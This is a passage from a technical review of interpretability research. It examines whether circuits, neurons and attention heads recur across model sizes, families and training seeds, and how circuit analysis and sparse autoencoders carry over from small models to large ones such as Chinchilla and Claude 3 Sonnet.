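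Removing heads gives a more direct comparison. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied IOI in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
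|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. In Pythia, removing heads that attend to the right name slightly improved accuracy, which doesn't fit well with the three-step circuit. Xu chose these heads by their attention and not by whether they copy, which may explain the result. Other heads may also take over when these are removed. However, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition groups together made the model prefer the wrong name.

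Xu's prompts or scoring may be unreliable, since Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. Even so, the three 1B models differ greatly, which suggests that the Pythia sizes agree largely because they share a training recipe.

### Grouped-query attention and *Architecture, Not Scale*

If families differ this much, a model's design may affect its circuits more than its size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues this by comparing three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. This saves memory when the model generates text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and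 two KV heads per layer, with each KV head shared by six query heads.

Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage on three tasks. The factual prompts were simple completions such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh analyzed both the facts that each model knew and the easier ones that all models in its family knew.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
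|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At face value, the Qwen2.5 circuits are far more concentrated, and a 7-billion-parameter model is easier to analyze than a Pythia model a fifth its size. Venkatesh infers that large deployed models, many of which use some form of shared keys and values, may be easier to study than people assume.

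The head counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia use different units, however. As Venkatesh notes in an appendix, removing one KV head disables every query head that shares it. One removal in Qwen2.5 therefore counts as one head but disables six or seven. The five top-scoring IOI heads in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to a single group, as expected if their scores are one measurement repeated. If query heads are counted instead, the Qwen2.5 models need six or seven for IOI, more than any of the Pythia models. For induction, six removals could disable as many as 36 or 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. Only the difference in factual recall clearly remains after this correction.

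Even there, the single crucial head may not be a circuit for facts. In the 1.5B and 7B models it is in layer 0, the first layer, and the same KV head ranks first for both facts and names. A component that every task needs would produce this result. Xu found that removing any five heads from OLMo's first layer cut accuracy on a sequence task by 57.5 points on average. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed heads in GPT-2 small one at a time to find those that mattered most for copying. Four of the top five were in the first two layers, and a larger repeat found no reliable sign that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic ($p = 0.274$).

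In Venkatesh's controls, removing heads in other layers caused no such damage, but that only shows that layer 0 is important. Measuring the damage to ordinary text prediction would help show whether the head does anything specific to facts.

The reported abrupt change in factual recall comes from comparing Qwen2.5-0.5B with the 1.5B and 7B models. Removing all attention heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B and 92.8% in the 7B. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but the comparison includes no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual. The paper is also inconsistent about how many removals it takes to disrupt recall in the smallest model, giving eight in the text and one in the results table. If the table is right, recall is equally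 concentrated at all three sizes and only its location changes.

The study doesn't separate the effect of grouped-query attention from that of other differences between the families. Venkatesh acknowledges that the training data, tokeniser and training recipe also differ, but considers the attention design the simplest explanation. The factual task also used different prompts, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions and answers for Qwen2.5.

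Concentration also varies between models that don't use grouped-query attention. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that two heads carry essentially all of OLMo 1B's induction ability, while Pythia-1B spreads it over six or more, although both models give every head its own keys and values. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training two models on the same text with the same recipe, one with it and one without. Researchers outside the large laboratories could easily run that experiment with models of a few hundred million parameters.

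## Whether a second training run learns the same mechanism

A model with 1.4 billion parameters can't start training from the same random weights as a model with 160 million, so every comparison between sizes is also a comparison between random starts. If a mechanism appears in one run but not in a second run of the same recipe, there is little reason to expect it in a larger model. When a small and a large model differ, researchers can't attribute the difference to size until they know how much two models of the same size differ.

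Small models make it practical to test whether a second training run learns the same mechanism, because they take less compute to retrain. With the compute it used to train Pythia-12B once, EleutherAI could have trained the 70M model about 140 times, each time with a new seed.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models, which a Stanford group had trained from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same architecture and training data to give the neurons the best chance of matching.

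Neuron 500 in one model has no special connection to neuron 500 in another, because shuffling the neurons within a layer doesn't change what the layer computes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore matched neurons by their activity. They ran 100 million tokens through all five models and correlated each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance, so the researchers also looked for the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted that correlation. For neuron $i$, the score is

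$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principle dictates that threshold.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may share fewer neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

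Most of the universal neurons are inactive on most text and respond strongly to something specific. Many respond to a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to negation, or to places in Canada.

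Some neurons are easier to describe by their effects. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, a growing number of neurons raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of such a group become more common. A few "entropy neurons" control how confident the model is. They write a large value to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects the logits. The final normalisation step then shrinks everything else, which makes the probabilities more even but mostly preserves the ranking of tokens.

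The five models could have learned many of the same features despite the low percentages. If a model spreads each feature over many neurons, two models could represent the same features without any of their neurons matching. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis for most purposes. A broader pattern, the shift from raising scores to lowering them, looked much the same in all five GPT-2 medium models and in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

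A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raised the models' loss.

### Fifty Pythia runs

The original Pythia suite has one run per size and dataset. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. This brings the total to fifty, including the originals, and each new run has the usual 154 checkpoints. They stopped at 410M because of the cost. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training text, so when two runs differ, researchers can't tell from these models whether the weights or the order caused the difference.

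Overall accuracy was similar across seeds. To see whether the models also gave the same answers, the group used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, two runs chose the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on many questions, and a researcher who studies one prompt at a time may get different results from each model.

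In two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, the loss suddenly spiked during training and accuracy fell. Anyone who studied only one of these two models could mistake a training failure for a property of 410-million-parameter models.

van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs returned to earlier ones. States derived from the 31M, 70M or 160M models also picked out the bad 410M runs, which is a modest example of upward transfer. It rests on just two failures, however, and the prediction became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computing.

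There is less evidence about larger models. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different seeds, data orders and subsets of the data. The variants predicted different next-token probabilities, but their predictions became more alike over training. Despite the title, this is evidence about the models' outputs, and two models can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms.

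### Five ways to have the same mechanism

Trott points out that researchers often ask whether two models have the same circuit without saying what "the same" means. He distinguishes five meanings, which are illustrated in the table using previous-token heads.

| Sense | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that do the same job | Both have heads that attend to the previous token |
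| Position | The layer, or the relative depth, of those components | The heads are about halfway through both models |
| Timing | The point in training when the components appear | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | Connections to other components | The heads supply induction heads in a later layer |
| Place in weight space | The geometry of the weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region in both models |

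Trott considers only function strictly necessary. The other four are facts about a mechanism, and any of them may hold without the others.

Trott tested position and timing on nine seeds of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), using a 2022 Mac laptop. He ran ten short stories through each model at 16 checkpoints and calculated how much attention each head gave to the previous token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

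where $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it. For each model at each checkpoint, he recorded the highest score of any head.

In all 36 models the score rose at around step 1,000, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation. That figure slightly overstates how regular the timing was, because 11 of the 16 checkpoints come at or before step 512, when the heads have barely begun to form and the score varies little. The checkpoints around the rise are also too far apart to show smaller differences in timing.

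Layer position was less regular. In the 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, these heads had only a weak tendency to form near the middle of the network.

Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token. Aoyama and colleagues had found no significant effect of size on when induction heads form, but their smallest models had about 50 million parameters. The delay in smaller models may therefore mostly affect very small ones.

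Models can develop differently even when the timing is similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of the internal structure of four small models with different seeds. All four ended up with the same overall shape, including a "spacing fin", but a group of tokens broke away from the main body in only two of them while the fin was developing.

Trott measured only where heads attend, and acknowledges that this doesn't show what they contribute to the model's predictions. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested the contribution of heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words. The word before "lamb", for example, can show whether it means food, as in "marinated lamb", or an animal, as in "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. The researchers scored the model by how well its internal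 representations matched people's judgements of whether two uses of a word were related. The model lost about a fifth more of this score when they disabled the two heads' attention than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer.

One of the two heads was less specialised than it looked. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it was acting largely as a previous-token head. Pythia-410M had heads that still attended to the right word, but disabling them had only about a thirtieth of the effect, perhaps because other heads did the same job. The researchers also tracked the heads of all nine 14M seeds through training and found that the pattern of specialisation varied between seeds.

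### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained models with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLP layers. They trained each design with two optimisers (rules that turn errors into parameter updates), Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They trained each of the 24 combinations with 50 seeds. They also trained ten models the size of GPT-2 small, five with each optimiser.

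They compared heads by their attention patterns. The tokens are the same in every model, so the patterns are directly comparable, unlike weights. For a head $i$ in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other model, and averaged the results:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\; s_{ij}^{(n)}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $s_{ij}^{(n)}$ is the average similarity, over 100 prompts, between head $i$ and head $j$ of model $n$. A score of 1 means that every other run had a head with an identical pattern.

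Middle-layer heads were the least stable. In an eight-layer model trained with Adam, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that short test sentences make models look more alike than they are.

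The dip in scores in the middle layers could partly reflect how varied the heads are within each layer, as well as how much they differ between runs. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer, so almost any of them would have been a good match. The middle layers contain the most distinctive heads, which are harder to match. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a chance baseline from their neuron scores, but Bali and colleagues did not correct theirs for chance.

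Training with weight decay, using AdamW, made heads clearly more stable in the attention-only models and in the eight- and twelve-layer models with MLP layers, while hardly changing how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights are part of the problem, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation ranged from −0.96 to −0.03 in models with four or more layers. (In two-layer models it is always exactly 1 or −1, because there are only two points.) The comparison of optimisers is better evidence because it measures the effect of changing the training.

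The group also removed heads one at a time to see whether the unstable ones matter. Unstable heads tended to be more important to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the trend is real, researchers can't dismiss unstable heads as unused.

Most of these models were trained on only 2 billion tokens, and the largest on 9 billion, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. Further training might make the heads more alike or less alike. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues saw heads take over roles from one another late in training.

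### A stable residual stream in different coordinates

Bali and colleagues found the residual stream considerably more stable than the attention heads, which would help explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions. However, they used a different measure for the residual stream, centred kernel alignment, so its scores aren't on the same scale as those for the heads. This measure compares which prompts produce similar activations in each model, and it treats activations that differ only by a rotation as identical.

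*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that rotations matter a great deal in practice, using nine seeds of Pythia-70M. From the third layer on, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed the activations of the others less accurately than guessing the average activation. After McCann applied the rotation that best aligned each pair of models, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variation. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones.

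A direction that represents sentiment in one training run generally represents something else in another, until someone aligns the two models. The same problem occurs between checkpoints of a single run. An autoencoder trained on step 3,000 of a Pythia-70M run failed on step 143,000, but recovered much of its accuracy after a rotation.

McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in different coordinates, but his results don't fully support this. In a toy model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations also scored 94–98%, so a good reconstruction shows mostly that the activations have the same overall spread. A stricter test checks whether each autoencoder feature responds to the same text in both models. After rotation, the average correlation in Pythia-70M was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so a good deal of the structure doesn't carry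 over, although much of it does.

### What happens to "head 9.6"

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit they found in GPT-2 small as a list of numbered heads. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 9.6 to copy names in a new run. The layer number is less arbitrary, but Trott's results suggest that the layer where a head with a given function appears can also change between seeds.

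A description of what the heads do and how they affect each other could carry over to a second training run. In this circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, and their output steers other heads that copy the remaining one. Whether the description does carry over needs testing for each circuit. In GPT-2 small, the induction and S-inhibition heads are in layers 5 to 8, counting from zero, within the range where Bali and colleagues found the least stable layers. This is a reason for caution but not evidence against the circuit, because a head could attend differently on ordinary text and still play the same part in sentences about John and Mary.

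Automated tools could search each new model from scratch, which would make it less important for circuits to recur. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another. Different tools can also find different circuits in the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two methods on the same tasks in the same models. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical sets). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If two research groups study different seeds with different tools, they could easily report different circuits even if the models work the same way.

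To separate these causes, researchers could use the same method to look for the name circuit in all ten seeds of Pythia-160M and report how often each role recurs and in which layer. The models are already public, so this would require no new training.

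## Small-model methods applied to large models

A mechanism found in one training run may not recur in the next, so researchers can't assume that a circuit from GPT-2 small exists in a model hundreds of times larger. The methods used to find the circuit may still be useful on the larger model if they give trustworthy results there, even if those results show that it doesn't contain the same kind of mechanism.

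Researchers have seriously tested two small-model methods on large models. DeepMind researchers applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer and, eight months later, to a commercial model.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla answers questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. The four options are labelled A to D, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter, and the study covers only the second step.

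Smaller Chinchilla models can't do that step. The table gives accuracy after five worked examples, scored either by the letter or by which option's text the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the 7B model knew a little that it couldn't express as a letter. The group also wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches the fragment "concent", and only the 70B model beat chance. Nobody could have found this circuit in the smaller models, which makes the task a better test of the methods than one that GPT-2 small can already do. (Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are simply rare in the training data, not that the task is hard for a neural network.)

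They began by measuring how much each component adds directly to the score of the right letter. The residual stream is a sum, so a single run gives the answer for every component at once:

$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{r}\,W_U\,c(p)$$

Here $c(p)$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position of prompt $p$, $W_U$ turns it into logits, and $r$ is the factor that the final normalisation divides by. They then subtracted the average over the four letters from each letter's score. A head that adds 2.0 to B and 0.4 to each of the others gets a net score of 1.2 for B, while a head that raises all four letters equally gets zero.

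Averaged over 128 prompts from six topics on which Chinchilla does well, 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To check this, the group took the outputs of all 45 components from a prompt with a different right answer and patched them in together, which recovered most of the model's accuracy. When the group patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the group could not satisfactorily explain.

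### The heads that pick the letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by what they attend to from the last position. Some spread their attention evenly over the four letters. Others mostly attend to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and a few late heads seem to amplify what earlier heads have written. The heads that the group called "correct letter heads" attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

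In a multiple-choice question, each letter comes before the text of its option. A transformer can't attend to later tokens, so nothing stored at "B" can show that option B is right. Instead, earlier heads, which the researchers called content gatherers, attend from the last position to the text of the right answer. Their output changes the queries of the correct letter heads, which then attend to the matching label. The researchers tested only some of these connections.

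In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in much the same way. In both models, then, the output of one head influences where a later head copies from, although the tasks and the information passed differ. This is a modest example of a finding that transfers between models, though the match is looser than for induction heads.

The next step was to find out what the correct letter heads look for. Each compares queries and keys of 128 numbers. The group collected these from 1,024 prompts and split each one into its average and the remainder, written $\delta$:

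$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta_q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

The first two terms are the same for every letter, so they can't favour one. Of the other two, only the last contained much information about the right answer. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in these remainders, and restricting the heads to those directions did not hurt their MMLU performance. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner that matches the right answer.

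The useful result is that the heads need almost nothing beyond these three dimensions to do this task. The number three itself is less remarkable, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

### Changing the labels

One explanation is that the three dimensions encode a place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels.

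| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. The match score multiplies the two together, so halving both would cut it to a quarter, and the head would no longer attend clearly to one label. The heads seem to combine a general sense of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. In the comments on Nanda's summary, one of the researchers suggested that this is because training doesn't reward a model for distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second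 choice" when the second option is always labelled B.

The group also tried to describe a correct letter head in a few lines of pseudocode, with variables such as "item number". They concluded that such names are only approximately right, and that predicting the head's behaviour on odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D, still requires the full linear algebra.

They concluded that the existing techniques applied readily to a model of this size, but that the results were "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". Nanda, a co-author, said more informally that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, though the software was painful and the manual search took many months. He guessed that explanations like this are messy in models of any size, and so felt slightly more optimistic about doing such research on small ones. The study can't confirm that guess because it included no small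 model doing the same task for comparison.

DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders could look for similar attention heads in other models but couldn't repeat these measurements or try a different explanation on the same heads. The group itself relied on colleagues to modify the company's model software, and one member rebuilt their own code to handle large models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

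In Chinchilla, researchers found it much easier to locate the important components than to say what information they carry. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with the second problem. For a list of activations $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most inputs, and a direction $d_i$ of length 1. The reconstruction $\hat x$ adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts all these values to minimise the average of

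$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. (The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise make every strength tiny and every direction long, which would satisfy the penalty without using fewer features.)

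The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of physics by two perpendicular directions, with strengths of 3 and 4 in a physics text. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature for "the" in a physics text would point between the two directions with a strength of 5, giving a penalty of $5\lambda$. If the combination is common enough, the penalty favors learning the combined feature, even though the model represents the word and the topic separately.

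### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP layer. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in most detail.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of the features is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting that feature to zero made Arabic text harder for the model to predict, and no single neuron had the same function. To find out whether such features are typical, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

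When the group replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the MLP layer. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5%. The group also trained a second transformer from a different seed. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so features were more consistent between the two models than neurons were.

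Bricken and colleagues cautioned that directions may be less likely to be meaningful in larger models, because with only one layer a feature's effect on the logits is almost a simple sum. They took some reassurance from parallel work on deeper models, which became Huben, Cunningham and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). That work used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-70M, a language model's descriptions fitted the autoencoder's features considerably better than they fitted neurons. The method found features in the residual stream as well as in an MLP layer.

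Cost was the next obstacle. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron MLP layer would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the model itself.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed by training their autoencoders on the residual stream, which is smaller than an MLP layer. They studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Before the largest run, they trained many autoencoders using less computation to work out how to divide a given amount of it between more features and longer training. Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, so outsiders can't calculate the number of features per parameter.

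| Features trained | Share that were dead | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

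The method transferred in the sense that it again produced features people could recognise and use. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to errors such as dividing by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value, Sonnet produced a false error message for correct code. When they forced it to a large negative value, Sonnet responded to buggy code by predicting the output it would have given without the bug.

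Most features in the one-layer model were much shallower, such as one for the word "the" in mathematical writing. Someone who had studied only that model would have known how to look for features in Sonnet but not what they would find.

The finding that one feature can split into several when the autoencoder has more features did carry over from the one-layer model to Sonnet. A single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in the one-layer model, and one San Francisco feature in Sonnet became two and then eleven.

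The 34-million-feature autoencoder was still far from complete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how common it is. The researchers estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion features in use to get its own feature.

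### Random features do almost as well

Researchers had published many criticisms of sparse autoencoders by 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) lists 2025 papers which found that the features generalise poorly across tasks, do worse than other methods in practical applications, and change with the settings and random initialisation. Another fault is feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers.

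Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests would reveal that an autoencoder had learned the wrong features. They first made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by mixing about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real text. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, which most researchers would find respectable. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

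The true features of a real model are unknown, so the group instead built autoencoders with restricted training. They kept the feature directions at their random starting values in one version, let them change slightly in another, and fixed at random what each feature responds to in a third. The main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. The scores below compare these restricted autoencoders with normal ones.

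| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well written descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model itself uses. Trained features may still be meaningful, because the restricted autoencoders also learned a good deal. Even with fixed directions, an autoencoder can learn when to use each one. In the version where directions could move, each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. A direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 along something learned from the data, which may be enough to make it useful.

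### Which faults were visible in small models

In an autoencoder with 4,096 features trained on a one-layer model, 168 features were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Nanda repeated the experiment on his own one-layer model in 2023. He found no dead features, but more than half were almost never active. Nearly all of these rare features responded to the same direction, and on one input 95% of them were active together. He couldn't work out what the direction meant.

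The share of dead features seems to depend more on the number of features than on the size of the model. In the smallest autoencoder for Sonnet, 2% of features were dead, compared with 4% in the autoencoder for the one-layer transformer. The Sonnet share was lower even though the Sonnet researchers checked less text, which makes a feature more likely to count as dead.

Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that combined features like "the in a physics text" might be a problem. They suspected that the sparsity penalty might be partly responsible, but thought the model probably did represent some combinations separately. They said they had found no satisfactory number for judging whether an autoencoder was working.

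*Towards Monosemanticity* included one control with random values, which shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a normal autoencoder on the result. Most of the interpretable features then responded to just one token, so the richer features must depend on what the transformer has learned. Korznikov and colleagues ran a different test, in which they left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their test doesn't need a large model, and researchers could have run it on the one-layer transformer in 2023.

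Experiments on small models showed early on what could go wrong with autoencoders, but not how much it would matter. Poor results in practical applications were harder to foresee. A one-layer model can't do most of the tasks people want to use the features for, so researchers have little chance to compare autoencoders with simpler methods. Gaps in coverage also matter more in a larger model that knows details such as the London boroughs.

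### Transformers with most weights set to zero

An autoencoder is meant to untangle a model after training. The alternative is to train a model that is less tangled to begin with. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, and concluded that it couldn't produce neurons with a single meaning. In their example, a text always contains one of four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to the first two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even though there are no other neurons to interfere with it.

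In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mainly restricted the connections between parts of the model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

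They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set accuracy with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

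The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a person could check every connection.

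A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may fail for another reason, but the explanation from an unusually simple model correctly predicted their error.

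Gao and colleagues worked through only three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) covers more of the model by testing single weights. The researchers could interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

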